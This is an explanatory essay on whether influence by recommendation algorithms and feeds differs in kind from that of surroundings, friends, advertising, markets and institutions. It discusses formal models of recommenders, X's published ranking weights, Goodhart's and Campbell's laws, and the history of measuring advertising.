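# How influence by learning algorithms differs from the influence of surroundings, other people, advertising, markets and institutions

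## How surroundings, other people and learning systems influence us

Algorithmic influence is the effect that software has on what people notice, choose and come to want when it selects content for them and adjusts the selection according to their responses. The best-known examples are social media feeds, the systems that place online advertisements, and chatbots. Most of these are learned systems, meaning programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The places people live in, their friends and relatives, advertisers, markets, and institutions such as schools have always influenced them too. It is an open question whether algorithmic influence differs from these in kind or is only faster and larger.

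### One evening in three versions

Suppose a woman, Ines, has a free evening and no plans. In one version of the evening, she goes for a walk through her town. She turns right because the hill on the left is steep. She crosses the river at the bridge, buys a roll because she smells bread outside a bakery, and sits down because there is a bench. The town has shaped nearly everything she did. The hill, bridge and bench are the same for everybody, and they will be the same tomorrow whatever she did tonight.

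In another version she rings her friend Tom and asks what she should do. Tom knows she has had a bad week and suggests a quiet concert. He adjusts to her as they speak, proposing dinner instead when he hears her hesitate. He also has his own wishes. He would like company, prefers Italian food to Thai, and cares whether she has a good evening.

Or she stays on the sofa and scrolls through a feed of short videos. She skips several, then stops for twelve seconds at a potter throwing a bowl. A few videos later, another pottery video comes up. By the end of the week, the feed opens with pottery. People at the company decided what would count as success for the software, and the software adjusted her feed to favour videos likely to produce more of it. Nobody there knows Ines or decided that she should take an interest in pottery.

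In *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson called what surroundings offer an animal, good or bad, their affordances. An affordance depends on a person's body, since a ledge at knee height for an adult is too high for a small child to sit on. It does not depend on what the person needs at the moment. Gibson's example is a postbox, which affords posting a letter whether or not the passer-by has one to post. So a town can suit one person better than another without adjusting to either. Other people are different because they respond. "When touched they touch back", as Gibson puts it, and what a buyer offers a seller cannot be separated from what the seller offers the buyer.

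The distinction is less clear than the evening example suggests. Gibson also points out that people alter their surroundings to change what those surroundings offer. Somebody put the bench there, and the baker may well have chosen where the smell of bread comes out. Behavioural economists use the term choice architecture for how options are arranged and ordered, and which one is the default. A town therefore reflects the aims of its planners and shopkeepers. But they have to make any adjustments themselves, and they do so slowly and mostly for all passers-by at once.

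The feed responds to people, although it is a thing and so seems to belong with the surroundings. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, treats this responsiveness as the central feature of what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the computer systems through which people now reach one another and most information. An algorithmic intermediary monitors the exchanges that pass through it and intervenes in them in real time, unlike a passive intermediary such as the telephone line that carries Tom's voice.

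It also differs from Tom in that it doesn't give Ines reasons for its recommendations. Brown (2026) observes in *Recommended Selves* that people have always let recommendations steer even their largest decisions, and that this is sensible because those who know us well can often tell what will suit us. A friend can also explain a recommendation. If Brown's partner asks whether to take a job, "you should" is useful, but it is more useful to add that the job would halve her commute, because she can discount that reason if she doesn't mind the journey. Ines can only guess why she was shown the pottery videos, and she may guess wrong.

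### Wiener's passive obstacle and adaptive opponent

The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew a similar distinction decades before anyone built a feed. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and spent part of the Second World War working on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be a few moments later. In the chapter *Progress and Entropy* of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he asks what sort of adversary a scientist faces and describes two devils. The Augustinian devil is mere disorder, or the measure of our own weakness. Uncovering it may take all our resources, but it does not change its ways to keep us confused. The Manichaean devil bluffs like a poker player, keeps his policy secret, and changes it as soon as we show signs of working it out.

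Wiener describes nature as an Augustinian obstacle, meaning that it is hard to decode but does not devise new ways of jamming our efforts. Mistakes therefore do less harm in physics than in chess. A physicist has as much time as he needs, so his success depends on his best moments. A chess player faces an alert opponent who takes advantage of a single mistake, so his worst moments matter more.

Ines's town is on nature's side of this line, since a map she draws this year will still be accurate next year. Tom adapts, though he is nobody's enemy. The feed also adapts, but without the malice or bluffing that Wiener gives his opponent. Its selection changes because the data changed. Dealing with the feed is still closer to chess than to physics in one respect, because what Ines has learned about it can go out of date, partly through her own reactions to it, and it records her lapses at midnight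 along with her considered choices.

In the same chapter, Wiener defines feedback as the ability to adjust future conduct by past performance. He distinguishes simple feedback, which corrects a single movement, from a higher sort that we call learning, which revises "whole policies of behavior". He considers a nervous system and an automatic machine alike in this respect, because both make decisions based on their past decisions. On his account, the feed's influence is not new just because the feed is a machine.

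### How a feed works

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a collection too large to look through. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, has a wider definition. It covers any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to its users or to set the order or prominence of that information, including in response to a search. The definition does not mention learning or data about the person, so an automatic list with the newest posts first seems to qualify. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a long review of the field, uses a narrower definition, in which a recommender can suggest items without a query. This is useful for news, since people cannot search for an event they have not heard of. It also means that the person need not have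 wanted anything in particular before the suggestion arrived.

Brown, following an account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, describes four stages in making a social media feed. First, software removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. It then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that might plausibly interest the user. Next, it scores each item for how much engagement it is likely to produce, based essentially on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Engagement means behaviour that the platform counts as success, such as clicking, watching, replying and returning. Finally, the software reorders the list, for instance so that one creator does not fill the top. Personalisation means choosing different content for each person in this way, using data about that person and similar people.

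A signal is a measurable response from a person, such as a click, a purchase, a rating, or the twelve seconds that Ines spent on the potter. The twelve seconds come from an example by Brown, who lists what they might mean. The viewer may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have caught his eye even though he has no preference for it, or thinks such videos are a waste of time and would rather see something else. He may have watched it because he hated it. Or he may not have watched at all, because his spouse was talking to him. The viewing time is the same in every case, so a system that has only behavioural signals cannot distinguish between the cases.

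The target is the quantity, computed from signals, that the system works to raise. It is usually a weighted sum of several predicted responses, used as a proxy for something harder to measure, such as whether the person found the evening worthwhile. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* notes that teams of people choose and evaluate a recommender's targets, so what happens inside those teams partly determines what the system does. The policy is the system's rule for what to show to whom, and it may change every hour while the target stays the same for a year. An optimiser is anything that adjusts an influence to raise some quantity, including a firm or a salesman as well as a learning algorithm.

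A feedback loop is a cycle in which the system's output changes what people do, and what they do changes the system's next output. In a positive loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction, as when one video leads to another and the viewer ends up watching more than she intended. In a negative loop, the change brings the process to a stop, as when a search engine answers a question and the person leaves. Feeds do not necessarily create runaway positive loops. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* reviews several simulations suggesting that optimising for engagement could push people into ever narrower selections, but it also reports that news personalisation does not seem to produce a less diverse selection than human editors do.

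### The model of Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman

The most useful formal description of the process comes from Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. An intelligent software agent, in their usage, is a program that has a model of its environment, acts on that model to reach its goals, and updates the model with what it observes. In the cases they study, the environment includes a human being, and the program's reward depends on what that human being does. The interaction goes round in a cycle:

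1. The system picks an action from those available to it, such as which video to show, and perhaps when and in what layout.
2. The person responds by clicking, watching, skipping or leaving. The response reveals something about the person, and it also fixes how much the system's action was worth. It is the system's reward.
3. The system updates its model, and the cycle repeats.

To describe how the system picks, Burr and colleagues borrow the standard formula of decision theory for expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by how likely each of them is:

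EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) · U(a, sⱼ), with j running from 1 to n

Here a is an action from the set A of available actions, and sᵢ is the present state of the environment, one member of the set S of possible states. Each sⱼ is a state that might follow, and n is the number of these. P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) is the probability that sⱼ follows if the system takes action a in state sᵢ. U(a, sⱼ) is the number that says how valuable that result is to the system. The sign Σ means that one adds up the products over all possible results. The system then takes the action with the highest total:

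a* = argmax EU(a, sᵢ), over all a in A

where a* is the chosen action and argmax means "the action for which this quantity is largest".

An example with invented numbers shows how U and P each affect what Ines sees. Suppose the system can show her a video of a potter or a football clip, and U is 1 if she watches to the end and 0 if she skips. If P, the estimated probability that she finishes, is 0.30 for the potter and 0.20 for the football, those are also the expected utilities, and she gets the potter. Now suppose the company changes U to count minutes watched. The potter video lasts one minute and the football clip three, and for simplicity a video she abandons counts as zero. The expected utilities become 0.30 and 0.60, so she gets the football, although nothing about her has changed. If the company instead keeps the original U and Ines skips pottery for a week, her responses change P.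 Once the estimate for the potter falls to 0.10, she also gets the football.

In the model, designers choose a fixed utility function, while the estimates can be learned. Burr and colleagues acknowledge that this is idealised. Many systems directly estimate how much reward an action tends to bring, without listing the possible results and adding them up. This amounts to a rule of thumb, which may be hard for people to interpret.

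The model also deliberately leaves out what the agent is made of, so Tom can be written into the same formula, with Ines's pleasure as one of the things he values. Because it describes a friend, a firm and a program in the same terms, the model can't show whether software is a new sort of influence. It does show one way the system can differ from Tom. Burr and colleagues explain that when the system serves Ines well, it has a model of her utility but does not adopt that utility as its own. Her benefit is a means to the reward, whereas for Tom it can be an end. But a shopkeeper who is pleasant to customers because it is good for trade is in much the same position as the system.

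### Coercion, deception, trading and nudging

Burr and colleagues then sort the ways of influencing a person by which part of the person's decision they affect. The person too is choosing from a set of actions, with beliefs about what each action would lead to and values for those results.

Coercion changes the actions available to a person by removing some or attaching conditions to them. A mild example is a promotional video that the viewer cannot skip. Other cases are hard to classify. In a German antitrust case about Facebook's terms for collecting personal data, regulators considered whether exploiting people's fear of social isolation was extortion or simply a condition of use that anyone was free to reject.

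Deception leaves a person's options unchanged but distorts their view of what those options will bring. Clickbait is the standard example, because the headline leads the reader to expect something that the page does not contain. The reader may reason well, but from a false premise, and so gives the system a click and gets nothing in return.

Everything else is persuasion, which Burr and colleagues divide into trading and nudging. In trading, the system offers something expected to benefit both sides, such as an article worth reading in return for a visit, or a discount in return for a purchase. In nudging, the system uses the person's biases and mental shortcuts, for example by attaching an emotional association to an item or showing that friends have shared it. It doesn't change the payoffs or misdescribe anything. A nudge can leave the person worse off, but it can also help, as when a fitness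 device gets its owner to go for a run she already meant to take.

All of these methods are old. People coerce with toll gates, deceive with false signboards, trade at market stalls, and nudge with sweets beside the till. If learned systems add anything new, it must be in how they find and apply these methods.

Burr and colleagues distinguish trading from nudging by whether an offer serves the person or works on a weakness. This distinction causes trouble here because the system's reward often doesn't reflect it. When clicks are the proxy, they point out, a system can learn what makes someone click without learning why, and it could come to exploit psychological vulnerabilities where its designers hoped for fair trades. This can happen without anyone intending it, which raises a separate question about manipulation and responsibility.

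Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, used this taxonomy to build a simulated society in which a recommender's target can differ from what benefits people. Individuals in a network play a game with their neighbours in which each either cooperates or cheats. An individual with a cheating neighbour tries to swap that neighbour for one the recommender suggests. The payoff from the game represents the individual's benefit, the share of cooperators represents society's, and the number of swaps represents engagement. Of the simple policies Carvalho compared, suggesting cheats produced the most swaps and suggesting cooperators the fewest. A recommender that targets swaps can therefore score higher by keeping people badly matched. This result depends a good deal on the set-up, in which only dissatisfied individuals look for new neighbours, whereas real people also return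 to services that please them. Carvalho's own finding is that policies trained to maximise engagement generally, but not always, led to worse outcomes than policies trained to promote cooperation.

So far the person has stayed the same while the system adjusted. Burr and colleagues also describe second-order effects, in which long interaction changes the person's own beliefs or values (her P and her U). An induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants, caused by the same system that measures and serves those wants. After such a shift, Ines's clicks would partly reflect how the feed had changed her.

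### Three tests for a difference in kind

In *Intellect*, an essay on whether the human mind is unique, the philosopher Mortimer Adler (2020) distinguishes differences in degree from differences in kind. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, like a longer and a shorter runway. They differ in kind when one has at least one property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't. Ice, water and steam appear to differ in kind, since we can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, but the underlying difference is only one of degree, in the motion of their molecules. Adler calls such a difference in kind superficial, and he hesitates to offer any example from physical nature that would not also turn out to be superficial.

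A striking contrast between a feed and a friend may come only from speed or scale. But a gradual change can still produce an important difference, as when slow warming turns ice that can hold a person into water that can't. It is safer to call something a difference in kind only if more or less of a property already present in older forms of influence cannot explain it. People mean different things when they say that algorithmic influence is new, so each meaning needs its own test.

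**The property test** is whether learned systems have some property that no older form of influence has. We have to compare them with the older form that comes closest to having it. For example, Tom and any competent salesman adjust to the person they are influencing, so this property isn't new, though it would look new if we compared learned systems only with a hill.

**The combination test** is whether old properties together produce an effect that none of them has alone. Wood, air and a spark make a fire, but no amount of wood will do it without the other two. Steam would fail this test, because adding more heat to water is enough to produce it. Tom already adjusts to one person at a time, and a newspaper already reaches a million people with the same page. Someone who thinks the combination matters has to name an effect of adjusting to a million people separately that a million Toms would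 not produce, and show that it occurs.

**The protection test** asks whether a defence that worked against older forms of influence now fails. People walk away from a pushy seller, discount the advice of someone on commission, and ask a friend for reasons. Passing the test requires showing that the defence worked before, that it fails now, and that it fails because of how learned systems operate rather than because nobody applied it. This is the most practical of the tests but provides the weakest evidence of novelty, since a defence can also fail when a familiar influence becomes stronger. Lazar distinguishes the means of power, such as law, algorithms or a parent's orders, from its modality, which is how someone uses those means, for instance by nudging or coercing. He leaves room for the possibility that computing has brought no "entirely new modalities of power", but insists that the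 prevailing means have changed. If he is right, defences against nudging or coercion that people designed around the older means may need rebuilding even where the nudging and coercion are familiar.

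## What is maximised: measured signals in feeds and in institutions

A feed ranks posts by a score, usually a weighted sum of predicted user responses. Schools, hospitals and ministries have pursued numerical targets for much longer, and researchers have described what tends to go wrong.

### How a feed ranks posts

For each candidate post, the system estimates how likely Ines is to click on it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

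score = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + wₖ·pₖ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one response, such as a click, w₁ is the weight of that response, and k is the number of different responses the system predicts. The formula has the same form as the expected utility formula in Burr and colleagues' model, with the weights in place of U. People at the company normally set these weights.

An invented example shows how the weights affect the order of posts. Post A is a news headline and post B is a rude remark about cyclists. The system estimates that Ines will click on A with probability 0.30 and reply to it with probability 0.01. For B the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.05. If both responses have a weight of 1, A scores 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 and B scores 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, so A comes first. If the company raises the weight of replies to 10, A scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and B scores 0.12 + 0.50 = 0.62, so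 B comes first. With the weight of clicks still at 1, B comes first whenever the weight of replies is above 4.5.

### The weights that X has published

Most platforms do not publish the weights they use to rank posts. The main exception is X, formerly Twitter, which first published much of its ranking code in 2023. In that version a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, but many other settings were missing. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the version released in 2025, tracing each decision back from the finished timeline through roughly 615,000 lines of code. At 13 points the audit could go no further because the code relies on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

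X published far more in August 2026. The new release includes the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main weights, and the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains how the code uses them. X has since changed some of them. The most recent figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the chatbot Claude.

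| Predicted response | Weight in August 2026 | Weight around the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 20 |
| Reply | 5, or 20 if author and viewer follow each other | 20 if author and viewer follow each other |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

According to a long comment in the code, each of these weights multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Hutchinson describes the weights as points per action, and many people on X divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. Suppose the system gives Ines a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it. The predicted like adds 0.025 to the score and the predicted report subtracts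 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel out. The weights partly correct for how rare each action is, so a low weight for likes does not show that X considers them unimportant.

With recent weights from X, 0.274 for a click and 5 for a reply, post A from the example scores about 0.13 and post B, the rude remark, again ranks higher with about 0.28. But if the system also predicts a probability of just 0.003 that Ines will mark B as "not interested", B loses about 0.17 and falls below A. A feed that rewards replies doesn't necessarily reward provocation, because the ranking also depends on how heavily the feed weights signs of annoyance and how well it predicts them.

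X then adjusts the sum to produce the final score. In the August code, it multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author. It also reduces the scores of further posts by the same author: the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. These rules reflect judgements about what makes a good feed, which the predicted responses leave out.

Bekavac and Mayer point out that nobody outside a company can confirm that it runs the code it discloses, and Mick found that the latest release lacks at least one switch that affects ranking.

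### When behaviour misreports what people want

Even if the system knew that Ines had chosen to watch the potter for those twelve seconds, her choice might not match what she would want if she thought about it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume a platform that wants to make its users as happy as possible but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has two sets of preferences, called System 1 and System 2 after psychologists' terms for quick, impulsive thinking and slower, deliberate thinking. Every item in the feed has a separate value for each system. If the next item tempts System 1, the user takes it, whatever System 2 would have preferred. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether staying is worth more than the other things the user could do with the time.

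A simplified version with invented numbers shows the consequence. Suppose Ines, on reflection, would like to stop after one video, but each time a video ends there is a probability p that the next one tempts her to carry on. She watches 1/(1 − p) videos on average, which is two if p is 0.5. If the platform finds more tempting videos and p rises to 0.9, she watches an average of ten and regrets nine of them. Now suppose the platform instead finds videos that are worth her time, and she decides on reflection to watch ten. Her viewing record may look the same in both cases, and a company that compares feeds by videos watched will see a fivefold improvement either way.

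Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that some content changes that raise engagement make people happier and others make them less happy, and that engagement data alone may not show which has happened. Good intentions don't solve this, because the problem is the assumption that people's behaviour reveals what they want. A company needs other evidence, such as what people say when asked or whether they come to avoid the app.

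*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives another reason to expect learned systems to favour impulsive responses. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between people, so they are easier to predict, and a system that learns to predict behaviour will learn them best. This argument is based on the psychology of judgement, not on measurements of any platform. It's plausible for clicks and viewing time, but weaker for responses that take more effort, such as copying a link to send to somebody.

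The inconsistency in the model is in the person, and shopkeepers encountered it long ago. If a supermarket chooses what to put beside the till by what sells there, it will end up with chocolate, including chocolate that customers wish they hadn't bought. The manager infers what customers want from sales, just as a feed's algorithm infers what users want from clicks. Misreading behaviour therefore fails the property test for a difference in kind, because shops do it too.

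### Milli's audit of Twitter

Milli and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected about ten tweets from the top of each person's ranked timeline and about ten from a chronological timeline of the accounts they followed. The participants then answered questions about each tweet, including what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

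The ranked timeline contained angrier tweets. Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Across all tweets, the algorithm raised expressed anger by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect by social science conventions. People also said the tweets it selected made them feel worse about their political opponents.

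Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so engagement was of some use as a proxy for what they wanted. But they did not prefer its selection of political tweets, even though the algorithm was reasonably good at finding material that people reacted to.

Much of the anger did not come from ranking. More than half of the political tweets in the chronological timeline were angry, and the participants had chosen to follow those accounts themselves. The audit also did not test which part of the formula produced the difference between the timelines. The high weight on replies is a plausible cause, since people often reply to argue, but testing this would require varying that weight alone. X has replaced the prediction model and changed the weights since 2023, so the percentages describe an older system.

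Milli and colleagues then ranked the tweets from both timelines by what each person said they wanted to see. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile material, but it also tended to give people more of what they already agreed with, partly by showing them less from the other side. Stated preference is also a proxy, and although it corrects for impulsive clicks, it may give people a narrower view of politics than some would want if they saw the whole selection.

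### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and psychologists described the general problem long before social media existed. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy. A measure of money in circulation might track the economy well for years, then stop doing so when the central bank used it to set policy, because banks and their customers changed their behaviour. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

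The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view in the 1970s through his work evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. Corrupting the number and distorting the process are separate harms. If a teacher alters pupils' answers, the test score is false. If she spends the year drilling them on likely questions, the score may correctly record what they answered, but they have had a worse education.

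China's provincial growth figures are a well-documented case. Leaders in Beijing have trouble finding out what is happening below them, so they have promoted or sidelined provincial administrators according to measures such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP), as Farrell and Shalizi (2026) recount in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. This gave the administrators a reason to inflate the figures. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace tested for this in 2016 by comparing reported GDP growth with growth in electricity use, which normally moves with GDP but attracts less attention. The gap between them widened in years when provincial leaders changed, when good figures would help a career most. This evidence is indirect, since changes in the structure of an economy can also change how much electricity it needs, but it is hard to see why those changes would follow the political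 calendar.

Bad figures can do far more harm than distorted feeds have been shown to do. Farrell and Shalizi also mention the exaggerated harvest statistics of Maoist China. The central authorities took grain based on these figures, and over 30 million people starved.

The provincial administrators' counterparts on a platform are mostly the people who write the posts. They learn what the ranking rewards and produce it. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. When a post gets the reply label, X says, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Beijing has responded to inflated GDP figures by looking for measures that are harder to inflate, and X is doing much the same with replies.

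A feed can also go wrong without anybody trying to cheat. Out of thousands of candidate posts, a few will attract replies because they are infuriating, even if the people who wrote them were just in a bad mood, and a system that ranks by replies will rank them highly. Ines, whose responses the system measures, is not trying to raise the figure either, and probably doesn't know what it is. Selection works in institutions as well, even without a deliberate decision to shade the numbers like the provincial administrator's. If a ministry promotes whoever reports the highest growth, it will fill its upper ranks with optimists and exaggerators, even if nobody changes their habits to win promotion.

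### The view that AI is a social technology

Some scholars go further and argue that markets, bureaucracies and AI belong to the same category. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which is mainly about the large models behind chatbots, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare these models with prices, election results and GDP. Each compresses what many people know, want and do into something simple enough to use. These summaries are all lossy, meaning that they leave out detail nobody can recover from them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble was building.

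Farrell and Shalizi extend the argument to feeds. A coarse-graining, in their terms, is a representation that keeps some features of a complicated thing and drops the rest, as a census category does for a population. When a platform guesses which video to show next, it matches a coarse-graining of the viewer, computed from data about her, with a coarse-graining of the available videos. On this view, anything that works at a feed's scale has to discard important detail, so they suggest asking which detail a feed discards and who gains from that.

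Their example is the grain market in nineteenth-century Chicago. To trade grain nationally, buyers needed to know its quality without inspecting each load, so the market sorted grain into broad grades. This helped honest traders, but it also let the owners of the grain elevators buy good and poor grain from farmers and mix the two so that the result just qualified for a better grade. The farmers felt robbed, but they struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and was rigged in ways that were hard to explain. People who post on X and find that hardly anybody sees their posts are in a similar position, though most of them lose less than the farmers did.

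This is a good argument that proxies and lost detail predate computers. It can't settle whether algorithmic influence differs in kind, because the shared property is so general. Farrell and Shalizi find coarse-grainings even among macaques, which signal submission to one another and so keep track of who would win a fight without remembering every encounter. Macaques, grain markets and feeds can all discard detail and still differ in other respects. Farrell and Shalizi accept this, describing AI as a new social technology and calling for research on how it differs from its predecessors, including in how often people update the models.

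### Whether platform staff can reinterpret a target

One possible difference is that people can reinterpret a target while they apply it. Farrell and Shalizi draw on Herbert Simon, who studied both public administration and AI. Simon and two co-authors described the choices facing the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that created jobs during the Depression. It was supposed to stimulate the economy and give immediate help to the unemployed. These aims could conflict, since a project that hired the most people this month might not do the most for business next year. No formula set how much weight to give each aim, so officials at every level had to keep working out what the agency was for.

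An official can also notice when a rule doesn't fit a case. If she must close files within ten days and one plainly needs longer, she can leave it open and explain why, or complain to her superiors that the rule is causing harm. The ranking formula has no equivalent step. It multiplies and adds, so a post that scores high because of replies no sensible person would count as success still goes to the top of the feed.

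The staff who set the weights can step in, though, and at X they have done so. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weight for replies was 13.5 in the 2023 system and 5 in the figures published in August 2026. It describes the way a platform combines its predictions as a design choice that the platform can easily change. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X began to favour replies from people the reader follows in July 2026. By Mick's account, X raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" four times between August and about the start of December. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms tend to adjust their weights frequently.

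Some of these changes are reinterpretations in Simon's sense. One example is the bonus of 15 for replies between people who follow each other. Somebody at X must have decided that a reply to a friend is better evidence of a worthwhile post than a reply to a stranger, and changed the target to reflect that. An official does something similar when she decides that some wording in her instructions cannot have been meant to cover a certain kind of case.

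The official can use her judgement on the file in front of her, whereas the engineer uses hers to change a rule for everybody, which the system then applies an enormous number of times before anyone looks at it again. The engineer won't see that Ines had a bad week. She may see from an experiment that a change made a million people slightly more likely to press "not interested", which no official at a desk could have seen.

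Many institutions also separate making a rule from applying it, which weakens the contrast. A machine that marks multiple-choice papers can't make an exception for a pupil who misread the instructions, and some officials have hardly any more discretion. X is also automating some of the judgement about individual cases. Its language model, Grok, checks posts for spam and attaches the labels for reply bait, so the system can now ignore the predicted replies to one post while counting them for another, though Mick could not confirm that this last step was already switched on. Such a label has roughly the same effect as an official's decision that a case doesn't count. But the post's author can't discuss it with Grok as she could with an official, and Bekavac and Mayer found that an auditor of the 2025 release could see that the model's annotations entered the ranking but not how the model arrived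 at them.

Contesting a target from outside is even harder. A pupil's parents can complain to the school, and voters can get rid of a minister. X gives outsiders some access. Its product vice-president, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that its engineers would consider code changes proposed by the public, and people who post regularly can download a file showing which labels X has put on their posts or account. These measures help people who write posts or read code, but do little for someone like Ines, who mostly reads posts and would first have to find out that replies have a weight.

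The engineers also have targets. If a company judges a product team by time spent on the app, the team has a reason to choose weights that increase that time, whatever its members think a reply is worth. The published weights therefore show only part of what is being maximised. *Better Feeds Algorithms That Put People First* (2025), by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms disclose both the weights and the internal measures they use to assess the teams that design their recommendation systems.

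## How the optimiser learns from responses: advertisers and recommendation systems

Advertisers adjusted their messages to people's responses long before computers could do it. Mail-order customers cut coupons out of newspapers or magazines and posted them to the seller. If each advertisement's coupon had its own printed key, such as a department number in the address, a clerk could count the replies to each advertisement.

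### Coupons, test towns and ratings

The classic account of the method is Claude Hopkins's *Scientific Advertising* (1923). Hopkins, an American copywriter, describes a man who sold a five-dollar article by mail and paid 85 cents in advertising for each reply. Another writer offered an advertisement he thought was better, but its replies cost $14.20 each. A third writer's advertisement brought replies at 41 cents each for two years. At 250,000 replies a year, it saved the seller about $110,000 annually compared with the first. Hopkins says people in the trade quickly find out how bad their own judgement is.

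Hopkins also knew that a reply is only a proxy for a sale. Some advertisements attract a lot of coupons from people who never buy anything, so he judged advertisements by the cost of gaining each customer instead.

For goods sold in shops, he compared towns. An agency would run a campaign in four or five of them for $3,000 to $5,000 and watch the sales, to "let the thousands decide what the millions will do". One food company was certain that people would prefer its product in a new form. It offered a free package in a few towns and wrote to the people who tried it, and almost all of them opposed the change. A few thousand women later tried another form, and 91% voted for it.

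In this system a clerk recorded the replies, somebody at the agency read the totals, and a copywriter wrote the next advertisement. For one client, Hopkins's agency tried just over fifty plans in five years, or roughly one every five weeks. The last plan was the best and cut the cost of selling by 75%. The agency kept its records so that lessons from one product could help it sell another.

Hopkins was also selling his own services, and he mostly reports successes. His claim that averages from a small test always hold for a large campaign is wrong, because two towns can differ for reasons unrelated to the advertising. Later advertisers reduced this problem with split runs, in which a newspaper printed two versions of an advertisement in alternate copies, so chance decided which version a household got.

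Broadcasters had no coupons to count, so research firms measured their audiences instead. From 1930 Archibald Crossley's firm telephoned American households to ask what they had listened to the day before, and in the 1940s Arthur Nielsen's company began selling national ratings based on meters attached to radio sets. A network executive could use the ratings to drop a programme or move it to another hour, though often not until the next season. An advertiser could use them to choose which programme to sponsor, but not to find out whether the programme sold the advertiser's products.

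### Why most advertisers could not tell what worked

A seller receives a coupon only because somebody saw the advertisement, but most purchases in a shop would have happened anyway. To measure a campaign's effect, an advertiser therefore has to find a small number of extra sales among many ordinary ones.

Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, showed how hard it is to measure whether advertising pays off. They analysed 25 experiments, most of which reached millions of customers, in which large American retailers and brokerages spent a total of $2.8 million on online advertisements. The experiments randomly assigned who could see the advertisements, and the companies supplied data on what people bought or whether they opened an account. These conditions were much better than most advertisers have ever had.

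An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical campaign. It costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person, which brings in 17.5 cents of profit. But the average person spends $7 at this retailer during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. An experiment on 200,000 people would fail to detect any effect 74% of the time, even though the campaign was profitable. With two million people, it would usually detect one.

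That only shows whether the advertisements had any effect. It is harder to tell whether they were worth the money. The typical experiment measured the return with a margin of error of about 50 percentage points on either side, so a campaign with a measured return of 25% might have lost 25% or earned 75%. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a return of 50% from breaking even. The typical retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to distinguish a return of 10% from breaking even.

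Advertisers can badly misjudge an advertisement's effect if they compare people who saw it with people who didn't, without running an experiment. If an advertisement costs half a cent per viewer and each sale brings $30 of profit, one extra buyer per 6,000 viewers covers its cost. Suppose the advertiser aims it at people who are already 10 percentage points more likely to buy. The comparison will then show a difference 600 times as large as the effect needed to cover the cost, and almost all of that difference would exist without the advertisement. In 2008 the president of comScore, a large supplier of data to advertisers, recommended this comparison in the *Harvard Business Review* and reported an improvement of 300%.

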